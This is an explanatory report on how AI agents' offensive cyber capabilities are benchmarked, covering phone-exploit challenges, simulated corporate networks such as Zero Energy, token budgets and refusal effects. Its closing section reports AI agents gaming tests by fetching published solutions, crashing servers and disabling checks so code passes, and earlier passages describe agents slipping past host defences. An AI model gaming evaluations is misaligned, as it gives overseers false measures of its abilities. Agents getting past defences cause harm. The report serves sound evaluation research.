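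In one challenge, the agent starts inside a phone app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder. Every model gets the same phone, starting point and goal. Irregular doesn't tell the models which flaw to look for, and may not know of one. In early tests, models looked for phone software that might already have the access they needed, then searched its code for a way to misuse that access.

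Small differences between phones can make such a comparison unreliable, since one extra app could create an attack route that other phones lack. Irregular therefore has racks of devices that it can reset to the same starting state.

Irregular verifies success by hiding a secret value that the agent can obtain only by achieving the objective. In the phone challenge, the file could contain the value. This method works for any route the agent finds, including one Irregular never thought of.

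#### Predicting and correcting difficulty

The designer of a CTF task knows the solution and can judge how hard the task is. A FrontierCyber challenge may have no known solution, so Irregular estimates its difficulty before any model tries it. The estimate considers factors such as how much attention security researchers have given the software, how many flaws they have found in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, Irregular starts with an estimate for related software, such as the browser, and adjusts it for the device and the objective. Irregular then places each challenge in one of four groups, from Easy to Elite.

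After the run, automated checks and human experts examine what the agents did, and Irregular corrects its difficulty estimates. If an agent solved an Elite challenge with a simple, well-known technique, the challenge was easier than estimated.

A weakness of the correction is that it relies partly on the performance of the same models that the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a new model solves eight of ten Hard challenges, the model may be very good, or the challenges may be easier than Irregular thought. Studying the exploits helps to show which, but failures are harder to interpret because a challenge that no model solves may have no solution. Irregular therefore judges a model on the whole set of challenges rather than on any single one.

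#### Partial credit and dated snapshots

An agent can make important progress without reaching its objective. To detect this, Irregular plants markers along possible routes. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the agent has probably got past one of the phone's protections. Irregular gives separate credit for such progress, and for finding a real flaw or building part of an exploit. Experts decide the difficult cases with help from an AI grader, whose scores are checked against theirs.

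Real systems also change. A zero-day becomes an N-day when someone publishes it, and a software update can block an attack that worked the week before. Irregular therefore groups the challenges, software versions and scoring rules into a dated snapshot, and allows comparisons only between models tested on the same snapshot at about the same time. A model tested in September might do better than one tested in June simply because someone published a useful flaw in July.

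This rule makes long-term trends hard to measure. To see how much a new model has improved, testers must run the old model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it. FrontierCyber also includes some old software versions with known flaws, which stay the same over time, but Irregular labels them separately because they test a different skill.

#### Early results

In one phone challenge, a model combined several flaws to reach private information. Irregular reports clear improvement from one generation of models to the next. It also says the tests have exposed previously unknown flaws in several products, which it is reporting to their makers. So far, agents in the tests usually face no risk of detection, which Irregular lists as a possible addition.

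Irregular's business is building evaluations, so it benefits if AI developers decide that older benchmarks are no longer good enough. Other evidence, including the results on Cybench, supports that view but doesn't show that FrontierCyber is the right replacement. When Irregular announced FrontierCyber, it left the detailed scores and methods for a later report. A comparison of predicted and corrected difficulty would be the most useful thing to include in that report, because large errors in the predictions would make a model's score hard to interpret.

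### What artificial tasks do better

Artificial tasks are usually cheaper to run than realistic ones. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per ExploitGym task, or roughly $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark, whereas GPT-5 solved several of the easiest CTF tasks in CAIBench in under 30 seconds each. A developer can afford to run CTF tasks like these on every new version of a model, and will notice if it loses a skill that earlier versions had.

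Results from invented tasks are also easier to interpret. The designer can plant one flaw, keep everything else simple and confirm that the flaw is exploitable, so that an agent's failure doesn't mean the task was impossible. The designer can also change one detail and run the task again, as Golinelli and colleagues did with their traps.

ExploitGym shows how realism can make a measurement worse, because real programs often have more than one flaw. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it did so without using the flaw it was given. Agents that did this had often found a more useful flaw nearby. Wang and colleagues count only the other 120 tasks as successes, because they want to compare how well agents exploit the same flaw. A real attacker can use any flaw that works, so all 210 matter to someone estimating danger. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 31% if only the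 intended flaw counts, but by about 8% if every captured flag does.

Failures are even harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Across all runs, including some that lasted six hours, the agents solved 239 different tasks. Within two hours, Mythos Preview solved about 66% of the solvable tasks if only those 239 can be solved, or about 17% if all 898 can. A CTF task with a planted flaw would have avoided both problems, but it would have shown much less about whether agents can exploit software that people use.

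Testers can use small tasks to explain the results of realistic ones. Suppose an agent fails to copy the file from the phone. If it never looked at the right part of the phone's software but can exploit a similar flaw in a small test program, it probably has trouble choosing where to search. A scaffold that makes it list every possible route might help in that case, but would make little difference if the agent found the right part and couldn't write the exploit.

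## Building a simulated network to attack

Small tasks can help explain why an agent failed a realistic one, but they can also hide large differences between agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had average success rates of 94% and 100% on small tasks that simulate network attacks. On Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Orchestration, the skill that CyScenarioBench isolates, matters much more over the many hours a range takes, so a slightly weaker agent can do far worse.

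The builder of a range makes many choices, from the network's layout to the program that checks for success. Each choice affects what a result means, and four recent projects chose very differently.

AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues combined their eight internal networks with a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to existing ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

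Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders hardened it by removing weaknesses that attackers commonly use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

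### Layout

The builder first decides how many machines to include and which can reach each other. The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections of a network, according to NIST. The internal networks in AgentCyberRange also average about 20 machines. Liu and colleagues put internet-facing services in an outer layer and internal applications behind it, and limit the connections between the two. Without those limits, an agent could scan every machine from its starting point and attack the weakest without needing lateral movement.

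More machines don't necessarily make a range harder. The attacking agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* captured every flag in a scenario with 30 machines, but only 52% of the flags in Dante, a 15-machine network from the training company Hack The Box, even though it had roughly eight hours for Dante and one hour for the larger network. The number of different problems an agent must solve is probably a better guide to difficulty than the number of machines.

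Zero Energy's network separates its most valuable systems, as careful companies do. It has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and a forest is one self-contained installation of it. An attacker who takes over the corporate forest should not automatically control the research forest.

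New networks are tidier than old ones. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or leftover systems from earlier years. A new network also has no neglected server like the one CISA's red team got in through, unless the builder adds one. An attacker has fewer ways into a small, tidy network, but also less to search.

### Where the agent starts

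An agent can start outside the network or inside it. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access. Real attackers often gain access through phishing, which is hard to simulate without staff to deceive. Starting inside also lets an agent that is bad at breaking in show what it would do afterwards.

Liu and colleagues test the two stages separately. The best system, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal ones. Both figures are shares of a set of tasks, so their product, about 5%, doesn't estimate how often the system would complete a whole intrusion. An attacker needs only one working flaw to get in, so a system that finds a sixth of the flaws might enter far more than a sixth of the applications. But some web flaws expose data without giving the attacker a foothold.

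The starting position also includes what the agent knows. AgentCyberRange has three levels of hints:

| Level | Web tasks | Internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws and other hints |

With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the internal ones. Much of the difficulty of the web tasks was therefore in finding where to attack, though GPT-5.5 still failed two-thirds of them with the hints. A range that gave every agent the most detailed hints would have made GPT-5.5 look about twice as good at attacking websites as it was on its own.

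### A planted route or none

Most ranges contain a route that the builder planned. Someone can follow it before the first test to prove that the range is solvable. The builder can also list the steps and estimate how long an expert would take. AISI could do all of this for The Last Ones.

A high score on a planted route shows that an agent can find flaws an expert put there, which is easier than finding flaws everyone has overlooked. The builders usually plant kinds of flaws they already know, and a model may have read about the same kinds in training. An odd setting or a forgotten file in a range is also often a clue, while most oddities in a real network don't help an attacker.

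Published solutions make the problem worse. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed their agents retrieving solution write-ups. Liu and colleagues have made their ranges public, so future models may learn the answers in training.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network with no planted route for attackers. Its builders used threat modelling, which means working out what attackers would want and how they might get it, and had the security design reviewed. Because the builders tried to close every way in, a successful attack is much stronger evidence of skill than it would be on a network with a planted flaw.

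Failure is harder to interpret, as it was in ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone could not have shown AISI whether Zero Energy could be broken into. The builders also had no list of steps from which to estimate how long an expert would take. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot precisely quantify the difference. Comparing the five months of building with the five hours of the fastest attack, as some news coverage did, doesn't measure difficulty either, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs.

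As a compromise, the web tasks in AgentCyberRange combine public flaws, flaws that Liu and colleagues planted, and real zero-days that they knew about but had not published. The zero-days give the researchers a known answer that a model is unlikely to have seen. However, keeping a flaw secret for a benchmark would leave the software's users exposed.

### Harmless machines and decoys

If every machine in a range has a flaw, an agent can assume that continuing to attack any of them will eventually work. Liu and colleagues therefore include services with no known way in, so the agent has to decide when to give up. This makes the test more realistic but the runs longer and more expensive.

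A service that seems harmless may have vulnerabilities its builder doesn't know about. A discovery like the ComfyUI zero-day, on a supposedly harmless machine, could let an agent skip half the intended route. The builder can count that as a legitimate success or remove the flaw before the next test, but should decide which before comparing models.

Decoys, or honeypots, are machines that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with them suggests an intruder. Agents in AgentCyberRange sometimes triggered them. If nobody responds, triggering a decoy only wastes some of the agent's time. The builder can add a consequence by ending the run or cutting off the agent's access, but then the results can't show what the agent would have done after one careless connection. It may be better to let the run continue and report how many successes the agent achieved without touching a decoy.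 The instructions should also say whether the agent needs to avoid notice, because otherwise it has no reason to be careful.

### Defensive software

Early ranges often had no antivirus software, so an agent could use well-known attack tools that many companies would block. In April 2026 AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Liu and colleagues included host defences in some of their networks, and agents got past these defences by changing their attack code but left warning signs. A range can therefore record both whether the software stopped the attack and whether it would have alerted someone.

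Zero Energy runs software that monitors each machine for attacks. It also has a separate workstation for administrators, and it signs or encrypts internal traffic so that an intruder cannot easily alter or read it.

Simulation can prevent some defences from running. Zero Energy's Windows machines are virtual, meaning they exist as software on other computers, and some Windows protections did not work well on them. The builders turned off a group of protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. The agents were trying to obtain an administrator's secret, so Credential Guard might have blocked some ways of getting it. A builder could use physical computers instead, as Irregular does with phones, but they take more work to buy, connect and reset.

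Keeping software versions fixed makes comparisons fair, but the software soon becomes outdated. Zero Energy's systems had no updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up flaws published in between.

### Active defenders

A security team can remove an agent's foothold only if it notices the intrusion. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that red teams gained control of the central account systems at two organisations, but only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. Because real organisations differ so much, anyone adding defenders to a simulated network has to decide how good they should be.

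People make the most realistic defenders, but they are expensive and learn from each attack, so the tenth agent tested faces a better-prepared team than the first. A fixed program reacts the same way every time, but only to what its author expected. AI defenders are cheaper than people and more flexible than a fixed program.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on each range by itself, then against AI defenders that could repair weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond to them. In some ranges they compared three arrangements of defenders. The first put a single defender on a machine that the attacker would probably have to pass. The second put a separate defender on every machine, without coordination. The third gave one defender full control of the network, so it could apply the same protections everywhere.

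In two scenarios, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none when it faced the most effective arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, it went from compromising 16 machines to compromising none. In an exercise based on a business network, it still partly succeeded, but compromised 45% fewer machines and advanced at a third of its earlier speed.

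Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to come from the business network, where the undefended attacker took 11 of 13 machines. A 45% reduction leaves about six machines, which is 55% of the 11 taken without defences but 46% of all 13.

The summary also leaves out a defender that did not help. The improvement on the business network came with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender. When the researchers replaced it with alias2-mini, a smaller model, the new defender detected the attacker ten times faster. But it failed to change the network's passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker again took 11 of 13 machines.

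It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from responding to the attacker. A defender that repairs the planted flaw in the first few minutes may make the range impossible to solve. In hour-long scenarios, Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to make its first round of repairs. To separate the two effects, testers could add a version in which the defender makes its repairs and leaves before the attack begins. If the attacker still captured nothing, the repairs would explain the result.

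A range whose defenders improve along with the attackers is a poor measure of the attackers' progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say AI defenders will keep ranges challenging because both sides draw on the same progress in AI. They may be right, but if both sides became twice as capable, the score might not change, even though the attacker would be more dangerous to a company with ordinary defences. Testers should therefore keep one defender fixed, with the same model, instructions and tools, and report results against newer defenders separately.

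Several of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the military and business exercises, or for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. They reported alias2-mini's failure but left it out of their headline figure.

### Objective and milestones

A program should be able to check whether the agent met the objective, whatever route it took. In Zero Energy, the agents had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research forest. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one gives control of the forest's Windows systems. The agents received no information beyond this objective.

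A test with a narrow objective leaves out what an attacker would do next. A thief after a company's research would have to copy large amounts of it without being noticed, which takes skills that such a test doesn't measure. Counting compromised machines, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did in some exercises, covers more of the network, but it scores ten ordinary laptops above the one server that holds the company's designs. Builders can avoid this by giving each objective a value before the test, although those values are partly a matter of judgement.

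Milestones measure partial progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. If AISI had counted only full completions, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that could not get past the first machine.

Steps vary in difficulty, however, so completing 22 of 32 does not mean that the model did 69% of the work. An agent may complete many easy steps and then stop at a hard one.

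When a range is a single chain of steps, testers also can't see what an agent could do later in the attack if it gets stuck early. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI could have learned more about the earlier version by starting some of its runs at the edge of the industrial network.

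A range with no planted route has no fixed list of steps, but the builder can still record important changes, such as the agent's first working login and its control of each forest. Agents should not have to reach these markers in a set order. In Zero Energy, a setup mistake let agents reach internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. A score that required taking over those machines would have penalised agents for finding a shorter route.

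### Reset and automatic checking

Every agent leaves traces, such as changed passwords and uploaded tools. If these traces remain, the next agent may find an existing way in or a broken service. Liu and colleagues use a set of programs called CAGE to start each range in isolation and restore it between runs. CAGE can also run different scaffolds against the same targets with the same instructions and number of steps.

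A reset can fail without anyone noticing. If the builder planted an attack route, they can check the restored range by running the known solution again. Otherwise, they have to compare the machines with saved copies and test that each service still works. These checks matter more with AI defenders, because the defenders change the network too.

Testers should also decide in advance which technical faults make a run invalid. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy ended early because of an equipment fault. Thesis9 describes the fault as unrelated, so it was reasonable to report 11 successes in 11 completed runs. If the agent had crashed the network through a careless attack, excluding the run would have made the agent look more reliable than it was.

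An agent may also report a success it did not achieve. CAGE therefore has a separate program that checks the target for evidence of the attack, such as proof that the agent controlled a machine. That program, like an audit log, has to be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

### Zero Energy's results

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it. The model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the widely quoted time, and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions.

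Besides trying known attacks, both Astra models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that they drew on knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the models and how much from the range, because an agent that can follow a planted route has less need to do research.

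To measure the models' skill, AISI tested them without the protections that OpenAI adds to its public products, because a model that refuses to attack can look the same as one that does not know how. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do, and of what someone could do with an unrestricted version, but they don't show that an ordinary customer could carry out the same attack. OpenAI told the Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access, according to Thesis9. To learn how well those safeguards work, testers would need to run the public product on the range and try to get around its safeguards.

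Software on each machine could block attacks automatically, but no security team investigated its warnings. The finding that the Astra models can get past these automatic defences still holds, but it is unknown whether they could do so without being caught. A median of 15.4 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to act, though the federal agency in CISA's exercise missed an intrusion for five months.

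Some evidence suggests that the models' skill at hiding has not kept up with their other skills. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so the improvement that made the difference was probably not in evasion. Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which suggests that Zero Energy is easier to attack than the best-protected real systems.

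AISI meant the agents to start outside the company, on a machine with no logins, and to break into an outward-facing system first. But a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats this access as equivalent to starting with a foothold.

The results therefore don't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. The times and costs may also understate those of a complete intrusion, because the agents could skip its first stage. However, the mistake gave the agents only network access, not a password or control of any machine, so they still had to take control of the research forest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with this advantage, so its failure is stronger evidence of a lack of skill than it would have been on the range AISI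 intended to build.

The narrower claim still matters because attackers can get a foothold in other ways, including phishing and stolen passwords. AISI also notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides little evidence about attacks by people and agents working together.

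Zero Energy may not be a typical company network. Zorz quotes AISI's technical report as saying that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", since most organisations use cloud services for at least some of their logins and security. An agent that can take over Zero Energy's Windows systems may need quite different skills to attack a cloud provider's login service.

### AISI's other hardened ranges

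AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions a series of harder ranges that AISI has built since April. Two of them, Doing Life and Doing Life Advanced, are useful for testing models for which The Last Ones is too easy and Zero Energy is too hard. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Doing Life as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. These defences are automatic, so they do not test how an agent copes with a security team that responds to the attack.

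AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model, which anyone can download, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with an Anthropic model from June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the scores. The table includes them with the scores from AISI's other ranges.

| Range | Main difference | Successful runs |
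|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Planted route, no defences | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Includes industrial systems, no defences | Claude Mythos Preview: none, then 3 of 10 for a newer version |
| Doing Life | Basic automatic defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10; Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Harder than Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 |
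| Zero Energy | No planted route, stronger automatic defences | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5: none |

Small differences in the table mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. Kimi's lead over Mythos 5 is also only one run. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off but used Kimi as Moonshot had released it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so this difference probably did not lower its score. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

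Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed on Zero Energy, but each had completed an attack on an easier range with basic defences, so they can attack some defended networks. A range of intermediate difficulty, or milestones within Zero Energy, would give more information about models in the large gap between those that always solved Zero Energy and those that never did.

### Checking a range before a test

Design reviewers could approve Zero Energy's plans without knowing that one router was set up incorrectly. The builder of a range with no planted route should therefore also test the finished network. A program on the agent's starting machine can try every connection that the design forbids and confirm that each fails. A check that included disguised connections might have caught the mistake in Zero Energy.

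To check whether failures are meaningful, the builder could copy the range and plant one flaw in the copy. If an agent solves the copy but not the original, its tools evidently work and it understands the task, so it probably failed on the original because that flaw was missing. This would not prove that the original had a solution. An agent that failed both versions might have a broken tool or unclear instructions.

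Difficulty is harder to establish. Experts could attack the range for a fixed time before any model does, and even a failed attempt would set a rough minimum for its difficulty. After a model succeeds, the builder can close the route it used and run the test again. If the model soon finds another way in, its first success did not depend on a single oversight by the builder. But each repair might remove the last way in, so a later failure would again be ambiguous.

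The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests in which the agent starts outside the network or from an existing foothold. If an agent succeeds only from the foothold, AISI will know that breaking in was the obstacle. Correcting the router also changes the range, so AISI will have to test the Astra models again before comparing them with newer ones.

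## Setting budgets, checking success and reporting uncertainty

The same model can score differently on the same test depending on its token limit. AISI has six small cyber tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and it solved the sixth every time too once AISI removed the limit. Its earlier failures on the sixth task came from running out of tokens, which someone who saw only the first result might have mistaken for a lack of skill.

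An evaluator therefore has to fix and report the token budget, along with several other settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scaffolds greatly affect agents' scores, especially for weaker models. It also identifies faults at model hosting companies as the biggest source of errors in testing. Hints roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score on AgentCyberRange's web tasks. The exact model version matters too, since AISI's two sets of results for Claude Mythos Preview came from different versions with the same name.

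### How scores rise with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular gave agents budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. This increase in budget is between four and five doublings, so each doubling adds about five points, and the next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

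AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in the scores of seven models as their budgets grew. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

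Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, suggests reporting a plain score when more spending hardly changes it, and otherwise a measure that accounts for spending.

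An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on twenty attempts of 2.5 million each. The short attempts give the agent more chances to get lucky, but none of them can finish a task that takes 30 million tokens. A report that gives only the total doesn't show how the tokens were divided. Long attempts also depend on the scaffold, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. AISI used a tool that condenses the earlier part of an attempt so the agent can keep track of what it has done.

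Large token budgets are affordable for a single attempt. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. But the full evaluation described in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, with five attempts at each of 107 tasks, would cost over $5,000 per model at that average. The paper also found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish one generation of models from the next. Cheap runs may therefore be enough to show that a new model is better, although they can't reliably predict which new tasks it will solve.

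### A comparable score or the most a model can do

AISI uses the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold to track progress over time, accepting that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models would solve so many of the tasks that AISI could no longer calculate the trend. For ranges, it uses the much larger budget because it wants to know how far an attack could go.

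Measured progress over time also depends on the token limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's estimate of the pace of progress over the past year was about 60% higher with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A low limit can therefore understate how much newer models have improved on older ones.

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings with which a model performs best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), agreed by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends grading every model in the same way. Evaluators may still give models different prompts if they want to see each one's best performance. The paper also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: a few for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the settings,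 and 20–30% for the reported score. Without this separation, evaluators might tune the scaffold to the test's peculiarities and mistake the result for skill.

Cyber benchmarks are hard to split into separate sets for tuning and scoring. A quarter of Cybench is ten tasks, too few for a precise score, and an evaluator with a single range can't divide it at all. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each set matters more. For a range, the best substitute would be to tune the scaffold on one network and report the score from another.

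Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most it can do, whereas someone tracking a trend needs results from comparable conditions. A curve of success against spending can serve both purposes. *Beyond Success Rate* produces one cheaply by running each agent once up to a spending limit, then working out from the records which tasks it would have solved under lower limits. This works only if the agents are not told the limit, as was the case here, because an agent told that its budget was small might plan differently.

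### How cost and refusals change a ranking

The researchers gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench tasks and counted every refusal as a failure. The table shows most of their results.

| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Refused attempts | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
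| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | None solved |

With the lower limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash matched Claude Opus 4.8's success rate at about a third of the cost per solved task. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore prefer DeepSeek, even though the two would tie in a ranking by success alone.

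GPT-5.6 Sol spent the least money only because it refused most tasks almost immediately. Fable 5 refused every task before using any tools, so its score of zero is not evidence about its skill. Refusals also affect the ranking of the models in between. Luna beat Terra overall, but excluding refused attempts, Terra solved about 77 of 78 and Luna about 93 of 107. Terra may have refused the tasks it would have found hardest, so this does not prove that it is the better attacker. The scaffold also ended an attempt at the first refusal, while a real user could have rephrased the request.

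The dollar figures divide the cost of all three attempts at every task by the number of tasks solved in an average round. Irregular's cost per success instead divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successful attempts, which would put GPT-5.5's figure at about 39 cents.

AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It later rises, as more of the money goes to agents that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an evaluator with little money. It is a poor guide to the greatest danger, because an attacker who wants one valuable target may be willing to spend more.

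A model that ranks higher on attack tasks may not rank higher on defence tasks. In the same study, agents investigated recorded break-ins from a public training exercise. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 81.0%, although GPT-5.5 ranked higher on Cybench. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Successes that do not show the skill

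In 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded through cheating. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases.

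| Test | What the agents did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and published solutions | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |

On Cybench, CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3, both now old models. GPT-5 downloaded a published solution, searched it for text formatted like a flag, and submitted what it found. Agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. All the models tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but no guess worked.

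In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading program recorded a success. Several models found shortcuts in the same few tasks. CAISI's version of the benchmark had only 15 tasks, so a model that found shortcuts in three of them could gain 20 percentage points without exploiting any of the intended flaws. One model's score can therefore be far off even when the average rate of cheating is low.

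AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that newer models still try to cheat, with every model it examined doing so in some cyber tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) says AISI tested five models, with 475 runs for each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs. This figure does not show that cheating has become more common since CAISI's study, because it counts attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI reviews its transcripts (the full records of what agents wrote and did) by hand, and knows of no successful cheating in the scores it has published.

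What counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. A real attacker can search the internet and crash servers. Agents also have legitimate uses for the internet, and CAISI saw them install software, read manuals and look up the factors of large numbers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore allows agents in cyber tests to install software and visit approved sites, but keeps its coding tests offline.

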